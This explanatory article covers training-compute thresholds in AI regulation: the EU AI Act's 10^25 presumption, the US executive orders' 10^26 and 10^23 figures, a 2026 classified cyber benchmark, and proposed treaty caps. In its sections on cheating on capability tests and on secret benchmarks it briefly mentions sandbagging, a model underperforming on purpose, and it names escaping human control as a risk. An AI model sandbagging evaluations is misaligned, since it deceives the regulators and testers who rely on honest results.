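# Training-compute thresholds for frontier AI in law and treaties

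## What training compute is and why lawmakers count it

A training-compute threshold in a law or treaty sorts AI models by how much arithmetic was used to train them. Developers of models above the threshold take on duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities, that mostly don't apply below it. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a one followed by twenty-five zeros. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set one at 10^26, ten times higher. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but California's SB 53 uses the same figure. Some draft treaties would forbid anyone to train a model using more than a certain number of operations.

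The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. A FLOP figure here is always a total, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total to the distance a car has covered. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs at its peak rate for a week. At that rate, it would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25.

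### The stages of making a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes.

Developers train a model in two stages. Pre-training is a long run on a broad mass of data that gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training then refines the model through fine-tuning on narrower data or through reinforcement learning, which rewards its better answers. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and it also uses compute. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 survey, found that every existing threshold regime ties its obligations to training compute and none to inference.

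Whether to count post-training compute as well is still debated. In a 2024 paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Heim and Koessler argue for counting only pre-training. They say that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training compute, and that models are fine-tuned so many times, often by other companies, that recounting each version would be a great burden. They also found that fine-tuning added little to the total, usually about 1% of pre-training compute and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. This last argument holds only while the share stays small. It also fits poorly with the paper's estimate that post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. To account for these improvements, Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold with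 the post-trained model in mind, perhaps with a safety margin of a factor of ten. The EU counts post-training compute too.

Lawmakers are concerned with frontier models, which usually means the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes models at or beyond the current cutting edge from models above some level of riskiness. A fixed number of operations matches neither sense for long. The cutting edge moves past it as the field advances, and it marks a constant level of risk only if a given amount of compute keeps producing the same abilities.

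### Two ways to do the sum

The method that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes first works from the model itself. (Epoch AI is a research group that keeps a public database of AI models.) To make one prediction, the computer does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter for every token in the training data:

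training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations. If the developer trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only the parameters used count toward the total.

The other method works from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

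Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised speed that it achieves in practice. Chips fall short of that speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation in large training runs is typically 30 to 50%, according to *Estimation*, the methods page for Epoch AI's database.

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of just under 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 35% utilisation, one chip running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) performs about 2.99 × 10^21 operations. Reaching 10^25 operations in that time takes roughly 3,350 chips, and reaching 10^26 takes roughly 33,500. At 30% utilisation, reaching 10^25 takes about 3,900 chips, and at 50% it takes about 2,350.

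Outsiders' estimates are much less certain than that. Epoch AI grades its estimates, and even a "confident" one may be off by a factor of three in either direction. A "speculative" one, such as its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, which rests on second-hand reports, may be off by a factor of 31. The EU and American thresholds are only a factor of ten apart, so an estimate of that quality cannot always place a model on the right side of either. Developers have the real numbers, but they still have to choose how to count. Some software counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and some as two, which can double the total. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed, but thought the details were not critical because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That seems right for a model far above a threshold, but for a company at 0.8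 × 10^25 operations, the counting method could decide whether its model crosses the EU threshold.

### Why compute says something about capability

The case for counting operations rests on findings called scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's loss, roughly its rate of error in predicting text, fell predictably as developers increased parameters, data and compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised these relationships in 2022. A developer who divided a known compute budget sensibly between model size and data could forecast a model's loss before training it. Developers acted on these forecasts. The compute used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year since 2010, and larger models were generally also better at exams, coding and other practical tests.

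Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, though, and loss predicts particular abilities less reliably than compute predicts loss. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when scores jumped. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Scores can jump on a test that gives credit only for exactly right answers, yet improve gradually on one that gives partial credit. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues replied in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. On either view, if a dangerous ability can appear abruptly on the measure that people care about, a compute figure shows that a model is more likely to have the ability but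 not how much compute it takes for the ability to appear.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, though each correlation is imperfect. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, neither of which has anything to do with training. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The proxy is weakest for specialised models, which can be dangerous but need very little compute compared with large language models. When researchers used one such model, the drug-discovery tool MegaSyn, to search for poisons, it found tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours.

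### What makes the number attractive to a regulator

Training compute is a crude measure, but it may still be the most useful one available, mainly for practical reasons. Large training runs require so many chips and so much money that companies plan them carefully, and a developer can work out the compute before training begins. A rule based on compute can therefore apply to a model that does not exist yet, for instance by requiring strong protection against theft during training. Capability tests cannot be used this way because they need a model to test.

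Measuring compute is also cheap, and cheating on it is costly. A company that wants a low score on a capability test can have its model underperform, a trick that researchers call sandbagging, and keep all the ability it was hiding. A company that cuts its training compute to stay under a line will, with the same methods, get a weaker model. (Better methods are another matter, since they lower the compute that a given capability needs.)

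The cost of training should keep small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run, assuming $1.80 an hour for an H100, a price they called rather optimistic. At the same price, the 3,350 chips in the example above would cost about $14 million, so their estimate implies chips working at roughly 70% of peak. These figures exclude staff costs. A regulatory proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, put the cost of producing frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The claim that only a few firms can cross the threshold is therefore much more likely to hold for 10^26 than for 10^25. It also weakens with time, because the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips had been doubling about every two years, which halves the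 price of crossing a fixed threshold over the same period.

Another advantage of training compute, according to Heim and Koessler, is that outsiders could in principle check a developer's figure, because a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model or its data. So far nobody does this routinely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them or of finding undisclosed runs. That may be tolerable for a domestic law, because companies that lie to a regulator risk penalties, but it is a more serious gap for a treaty between rival countries.

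### A first filter

Given these strengths and weaknesses, Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as an initial filter, picking out the few models that deserve a closer look. Crossing it should trigger requirements that impose little burden if the model turns out to be harmless, such as notifying the government, running capability tests and assessing the risks. The safeguards the developer must adopt should then depend on the results of those tests, not on the operation count. Precautions such as tighter security can start at the threshold, provided that the developer may drop them once the model proves safe.

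Other fields of regulation also use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. In its ecological risk assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and only then studies the site in detail. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a platform does not become dangerous at exactly that number.

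Heim and Koessler also hold that most AI rules should not depend on compute. Discrimination by hiring software depends on how an employer uses it, and copyright problems arise for small models as well as large ones. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor stand-in for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler concede much of the first point and accept that the numbers will need updating. The remaining disagreement is over whether any better measure is available before a model exists. Risk estimates and capability tests track danger more closely, but they are expensive and immature, and they come too late to decide who must report a planned run.

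### Definition, presumption and cap

A number can do three different jobs in a legal text, and the filter argument does not support all of them equally.

The American executive order used the compute threshold as a definition. Companies had to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, even if they could show that it was harmless. This is the simplest arrangement to apply, but if the number turns out to be wrong, the only remedy is to change it. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly.

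The EU AI Act uses its compute threshold as a rebuttable presumption. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, unless its provider can persuade the European Commission otherwise. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold but doesn't pose systemic risk therefore has to argue its case. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users.

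A cap prohibits training above a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which give figures. These four would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Three of them also set a lower threshold, between 10^22 and 10^25, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring. One proposal would ban training above 10^25 operations, while two others would start requiring a licence or monitoring at that level.

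A badly placed threshold does much more harm in a cap than in a reporting rule. If a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to file paperwork. If a cap catches one, nobody may build the model, and no later test can correct the error unless the treaty allows exceptions. Some proposals do allow them, for instance for an international safety consortium or for training runs with strong evidence of safety. Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb is that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, other things being equal. Supporters of a cap must also argue that the danger is grave enough to justify forbidding some harmless models along with the harmful ones.

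### The proposals of 2023

Public proposals for a compute threshold appeared in mid-2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. That July, in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) asked governments to register large models confidentially and make it illegal to use unregistered ones. They proposed a threshold "near and slightly above" GPT-4, based on capabilities and on size, measured in parameters or compute, but did not specify a number of operations.

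Anderljung and colleagues suggested a figure in the same month. Their white paper had 24 authors, including Hadfield, Hooker (later a critic of compute thresholds) and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though it noted that not all of them endorsed every claim. It defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety, but nobody could tell in advance which planned models would fit that definition. An appendix offered options without a definite recommendation. The simplest was to treat any such model above some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 operations, as potentially dangerous. A footnote gave the reason for this figure, which was that it was perhaps more than any model had used up to that point.

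The same appendix anticipated much of the later debate. It suggested lowering the threshold over time by formula, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation, because better algorithms would produce more capable models with the same compute. It also suggested light duties for open releases at a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold, because someone could download a free model from just below the threshold and train it further. It considered replacing the compute threshold with a rule covering any model more capable than the best one already shown to be safe, but concluded that it would be hard to predict which of two models would be more capable.

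They also proposed exempting any model trained with less than 10^26 operations, and they estimated that the compute for a run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more. The exemption would apply without further inquiry, so academics and small companies could be certain that the rules didn't cover them. Less than four months later, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that included the same figure.

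## The 2023 US executive order: 10^26 operations, and 10^23 for biology

The order was the first working example of a compute threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intention to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these models largely by what they could do. They had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws.

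A company cannot check a definition like that before it trains a model. Section 4.2(b) supplied numbers that it could check. The Secretary was to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and until that happened the duty applied to:

- any model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained primarily on biological sequence data (such as the order of the letters in DNA) with more than 10^23 operations;
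- any computing cluster in a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The two model thresholds are total numbers of operations, while the cluster threshold is a speed in operations per second. Some press reports, including ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, wrongly gave 10^26 as a speed, which would be a million times the cluster threshold. A cluster exactly at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days at peak speed, or in about a month at 35% utilisation. The order did not explain the cluster figure, but these times suggest that it covered facilities able to train a reportable model within weeks. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* put the cluster threshold at around 50,000 H100 chips, counting each chip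 at nearly 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At the peak speed of just under 10^15 used in the earlier examples, it would take about 100,000.

A company above the model threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training, its protections against theft, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Owners of large clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Section 4.2(c) also told the Secretary to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, again with 10^26 as the interim figure. None of these provisions required permission to train or release a model. Even so, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expected American developers above the threshold to spend a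 lot of time dealing with government agencies (*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, 2024).

The order defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, so a literal reader might count storing a number as well as multiplying it. It did not say whether post-training compute counted toward the total. The reporting duty applied to dual-use foundation models, but the interim thresholds applied to "any model" above them. Morrison Foerster thought the likely explanation was that any model above a threshold automatically counted as a dual-use foundation model.

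### Why 10^26

The order gave no reason for the figure, but officials gave one when they announced it. A senior administration official said the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and was aimed mainly at the next generation of models, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), published in TIME, reported a similar explanation from Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre had attended a briefing where an official said that the figure was set to leave out current models and would probably catch the next generation of the most advanced ones.

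These statements are the documented rationale, and they concern timing. They include no claim that a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 operations. The usual summary is that the threshold was just above the training compute of every model then in existence, but some parts of that summary are better supported than others.

Probably no existing model exceeded the threshold, although the public evidence in 2023 was thin. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. But it grades that estimate as speculative and allows for an error large enough to put GPT-4 at about six times the threshold. The official at the announcement was also cautious, beginning the remark with "My understanding is". Later evidence supports the claim, however. Heim and Koessler noted that as of July 2024 nobody had officially reported a model that met the threshold, and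 ABC News found no publicly available model above it that September.

The phrase "just above" is more doubtful. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, a company could have used four times GPT-4's compute without having to report it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave a doubling time of six months for training compute. At that pace, a fivefold gap closes in about 14 months, so the first model above 10^26 would have been expected around May 2024, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

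Models seem to have crossed the threshold later than that. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports estimates that, by April 2025, two publicly available models had used more than 10^26 operations and about 30 had used more than 10^25. The order had lapsed by then, after just under 15 months in force, so it may have applied to very few released models or none. But companies also had to report planned and ongoing training, and ABC News thought it likely that some had started building models above the threshold by September 2024. The threshold therefore probably mattered more for plans and unfinished runs than for finished models.

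The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues probably influenced the choice of number, since it had already suggested 10^26 for much the same reason. The order does not cite the paper, though, and it would not be surprising if two groups looking for a round number above GPT-4's training compute had picked the same one. *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, an analysis published at the time in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the threshold arbitrary. That seems fair for the exact figure. A threshold of 2 × 10^26 would also have served the officials' stated purpose, and with compute doubling every six months, it would have covered the same generation of models about half a year later.

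Other people later linked the number to danger. By September 2024, ABC News was describing 10^26 as a signal, for some lawmakers and safety advocates, of computing power that might let AI help create weapons of mass destruction. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had reused the figure in a California bill, argued more modestly that it excluded many models that, on current evidence, lacked the ability to cause critical harm. This is a better argument because it depends only on what testers had found in models below the threshold, but it gets weaker as developers learn to do more with the same compute. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said the measure was already starting to become obsolete for this reason.

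The threshold also had critics who thought it would hold back useful models. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, conceded that such thresholds "are not capturing exactly what we want them to capture", but called that a poor argument for doing nothing. Horowitz's objection is weak because a reporting duty would not have stopped anyone from training such a model.

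Evasion was a more practical worry. Kaushik, another expert in Henshall's article, pointed out that companies might aim for similar performance with less compute, particularly if reporting put their trade secrets at risk. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build models and clusters just below the thresholds, much as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just under US export limits.

### Why 10^23 for biology

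The biology threshold was a thousand times lower, about a third of the 3.14 × 10^23 operations that Morrison Foerster gives for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Under the assumptions of the earlier hardware example, about 34 H100 chips could reach it in 100 days. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, this would cost roughly $70,000. Many universities could afford that, so the argument that a compute threshold affects only a few rich companies doesn't apply to biology.

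No official explanation of the figure appears to be public, but the order does show the concern behind it. Until the government published guidance on red-team tests, companies had to report the results of any tests of whether their models made biological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use. Section 4.4 also required the Secretary of Defense to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, of how AI could increase biological risks, including the risks from models trained on biological data. The administration thus set a threshold for these models while it was still studying how dangerous they were, which was easier to justify because the threshold was interim.

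The usual explanation for the lower biology threshold is an inference by outsiders. A witness told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the order set a lower threshold because systems trained on biological sequences would need less computing power to learn how to make a bioweapon. That would explain a threshold below 10^26, but not the choice of 10^23 over 10^22 or 10^24. The same witness advised leaving any such number to regulators rather than putting it in legislation, because it would change quickly.

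It is also unclear whether the biology threshold was meant to exceed the training compute of existing models. The officials' remarks about the next generation concerned state-of-the-art systems on the market and the 10^26 threshold, and no comparable remarks about biology are on record. Applying the usual account of the order to the 10^23 threshold would therefore require separate evidence.

The order did not define "primarily", so a developer that mixed genetic sequences with ordinary text would have to judge which threshold applied. Morrison Foerster reads the order as treating every model above a threshold as a dual-use foundation model, but this is hard to apply to a specialised biology model, which may not have tens of billions of parameters or be useful "across a wide range of contexts". The order set no lower threshold for chemistry, so a small tool such as the drug-discovery model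 MegaSyn would have fallen outside it.

### The reporting rule and the export rule

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The law firm Morrison Foerster questioned whether the Act allowed him to require reports about AI models, since an executive order binds private companies only where the Constitution or Congress has given the president the power.

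In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to put the order's general instruction into practice, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Companies would have had to file quarterly reports and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The bureau expected the rule to affect only a small number of "well-resourced technology companies". Those that failed to comply would risk civil and criminal penalties, according to *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, by the law firm Hinckley Allen, which expected a final version within months.

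No replacement for the interim thresholds appeared before the change of administration. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This also ended the interim thresholds.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an export framework that used the same threshold. It placed controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which it called "controlled models". According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the aim was to keep leadership in AI among the United States and its allies. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without its developer, so sending them abroad amounts to exporting the model.

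The executive order used 10^26 to decide which models the government would ask for information about, whereas the export rule used it to restrict where developers could send their models. Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb, that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, would suggest a higher number for the export rule. In October 2023, 10^26 was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, but by early 2025 the largest models were reaching it. The bureau could change the threshold, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

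### Executive Order 14409: a classified benchmark

The next federal threshold for frontier models had no operation count. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on 2 June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026), a select group of security professionals had by then received early access to an AI product that could reportedly find software vulnerabilities faster than human researchers. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with new models before their release, but Trump walked away from it in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final text allows up to 30 days.

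Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of standard tests of AI models' abilities in cyber operations. The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials. A developer can ask the government to assess a model during development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing.

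The order does not define a covered frontier model, and the public still has no definition. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final but disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The White House also would not reveal who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

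### What a benchmark gains and loses

A test of hacking ability directly measures what worries the government, which an operation count tracks only loosely. Fine-tuning can make a model much better at hacking while adding little to its training compute, but a new round of testing should detect the improvement. Better algorithms also make a fixed operation count less useful over time, and they do not make the test obsolete in the same way. Under a test-based rule, a very large model with little ability to carry out cyber attacks would not be covered, and a company would gain nothing by designing a model to stay just under 10^26.

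The main loss is predictability. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that a developer should be able to tell before a training run ends whether its model will face review. Developers can do this with a published operation count but not with a benchmark, which also comes too late to trigger protections during training, such as the security measures that companies had to report under the 2023 order. De Mooy also describes the effects of unpredictability in the summer of 2026, when a government export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days and OpenAI had to restrict access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks after launch. Neither episode followed published criteria, and the companies' customers had no way to plan for them.

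Keeping a benchmark secret stops developers from training a model to pass its tests, but they can still have the model underperform on purpose. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government applies the same standard to every company, or whether the pass mark is sensible. The pass mark may be as arbitrary as the threshold of 10^26 operations was, but critics could see that threshold and argue about it.

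A benchmark also doesn't identify which models to test. The 2023 order used a compute threshold for this, and companies above it had to report to the government. Under the 2026 order, the government depends on developers to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline or if the criteria are too narrow. In late August, a senior NSA official said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Wanting access to every model is understandable when nothing narrows the field first, but it would mean a great deal of testing to find very few dangerous models.

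The 2026 order's tests also cover only cyber capabilities. Compute is a blunt measure, but a 10^26 threshold brings scrutiny to any model that crosses it, whether the danger is hacking, weapons design or escaping human control. The 2026 order has no counterpart to the 10^23 biology threshold, so a specialised biological model could be dangerous and never count as covered. DLA Piper thinks similar mechanisms could follow for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

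Staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, responded on the day of the signing in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien. Theo Bearman called for the definition to cover other dangerous domains and for independent evaluators to share the testing. Joe O'Brien was concerned about models that companies use internally and never release. The government's 30-day window runs up to a planned release, so a company that plans no release may have no occasion to offer its model for review. The 2023 order handled this better because its reporting duty began when a company intended to develop a model.

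De Mooy proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a screen, based on compute or capabilities, so that developers know when to expect a review. Export controls already work this way. For decades the government has published the key lengths at which encryption products come under control, while keeping its assessment methods secret. A compute screen would be close to the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 draft bill, would restore 10^26 as the federal threshold.

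## The EU AI Act: 10^25 operations as a presumption of systemic risk

The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations is meant to "capture the most advanced models", according to the European Commission's official questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The American threshold, by contrast, was meant to leave out existing models. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) report in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that, according to the Commission, the European threshold already captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini.

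Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute lies between the two thresholds, so the two governments seem to have looked at much the same model and set one threshold below it and the other above it. The estimate is rough, and GPT-4 could have used less than 10^25 operations.

The Commission, citing Epoch AI, wrote that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. That is several times Heim and Koessler's estimate, which covered only chip rental. The Commission acknowledged that the "handful of companies" then developing such models might grow in number.

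### How the number entered the law

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by its use. Software that screened job applicants, for instance, would face strict duties whatever technique it used. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text. ChatGPT fitted this scheme badly because one model could serve thousands of uses. Lawmakers responded by adding a separate set of rules for models, according to *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025). In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, describes a "near derailment" of the whole Act at this stage.

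In November 2023, press reports described a joint paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models and called for mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. The best-known European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were also lobbying against strict rules. Under the deal negotiators reached in early December, providers of all general-purpose models would have documentation and copyright duties, and only providers of the most capable models would have safety duties.

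The published law does not record who proposed 10^25. Most of what outsiders know about the bargaining comes from press reports and leaked drafts, which are weaker evidence than the Commission's stated reason. The number may well have helped negotiators reach a deal, because a threshold near GPT-4's scale put the safety duties on the largest American developers and spared the much smaller models that European companies had released by then. A weaker form of the three governments' codes also remained in the final Act, which lets companies use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

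### From an operation count to a legal duty

The threshold depends on the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk as risk that comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and could do large-scale harm to areas such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 51 puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has such capabilities, judged with suitable tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

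The Commission had not yet specified those tools and benchmarks when the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The presumption at 10^25 operations in Article 51(2) serves as a substitute for them. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do and 10^25 as an "initial threshold".

Under Article 52(1), a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before pre-training begins, because they plan large runs in advance. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases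 its enforcement on them. A company whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute during and after training, in case later work takes the model over it.

The notification includes the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it. A company may use any method that it honestly believes is accurate to within 30%. Near the threshold, an estimate within this tolerance can fall on the opposite side from the actual compute. A company that reports 0.8 × 10^25 could have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, and one that reports 1.3 × 10^25 could have used as little as 0.91 × 10^25.

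The provider of a model in the systemic-risk class must also test it, including with deliberate attacks; assess and reduce its systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. The Act's exemptions for many open-source models do not cover models in this class. Breaches can bring fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

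### Arguing against the presumption

Article 52(2) lets a company argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The company must send its arguments with the notification. The European Commission expects it to show, using actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model does not match the most advanced models, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, architecture and training data. The company bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Promises of good safeguards do not count because, in the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risk, which the company must go on managing.

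A company that contests the presumption must still meet the safety duties while the Commission decides. The duties end only when the Commission tells the company that it accepts the arguments. The company must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft of its decision and hear its reply.

The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds 10^25. The standard for high-impact capabilities therefore rises as the field advances, while the compute threshold stays fixed. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations would have been close to the frontier in 2023, but by 2026 its developer would have a good case that it was not. The Act reserves such rebuttals for exceptional cases. If the presumption turns out to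 be wrong for most models just above the threshold, rebuttals will become routine, and officials will spend their time reviewing arguments about unremarkable models.

The guidelines also describe no procedure for reassessing a model that met the systemic-risk criteria when its developer notified the Commission but has since fallen behind the most advanced models. Only models that the Commission itself designated have a set procedure for reassessment.

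### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria it should consider, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

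A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. If a provider fails to report a model that crossed the threshold, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

The Act lets the Commission designate models below the threshold, which answers Carey's objection that the threshold wrongly treats such models as having no potential for systemic risk. His complaint that the criteria give companies little certainty is stronger. Annex XIII does not weight its criteria, so a developer at 5 × 10^24 operations cannot work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. The compute threshold is the only part of the scheme that a company can check by calculation.

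### 10^23 operations for general-purpose models

The European Commission's guidelines added a second, lower threshold for deciding which models count as general-purpose. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which gives a small developer little to check its model against. The Commission therefore treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The American order used the same number for biology models, but the two rules are unrelated.

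The 10^23 figure comes from a remark in the Act's recitals that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. At six operations per parameter per token, a one-billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 after about 16.7 trillion tokens. The Commission checked the figure against eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations, and only one was below 10^23. That model was the largest of the eight, and the smallest was above 10^23, so parameter count matches training compute only loosely.

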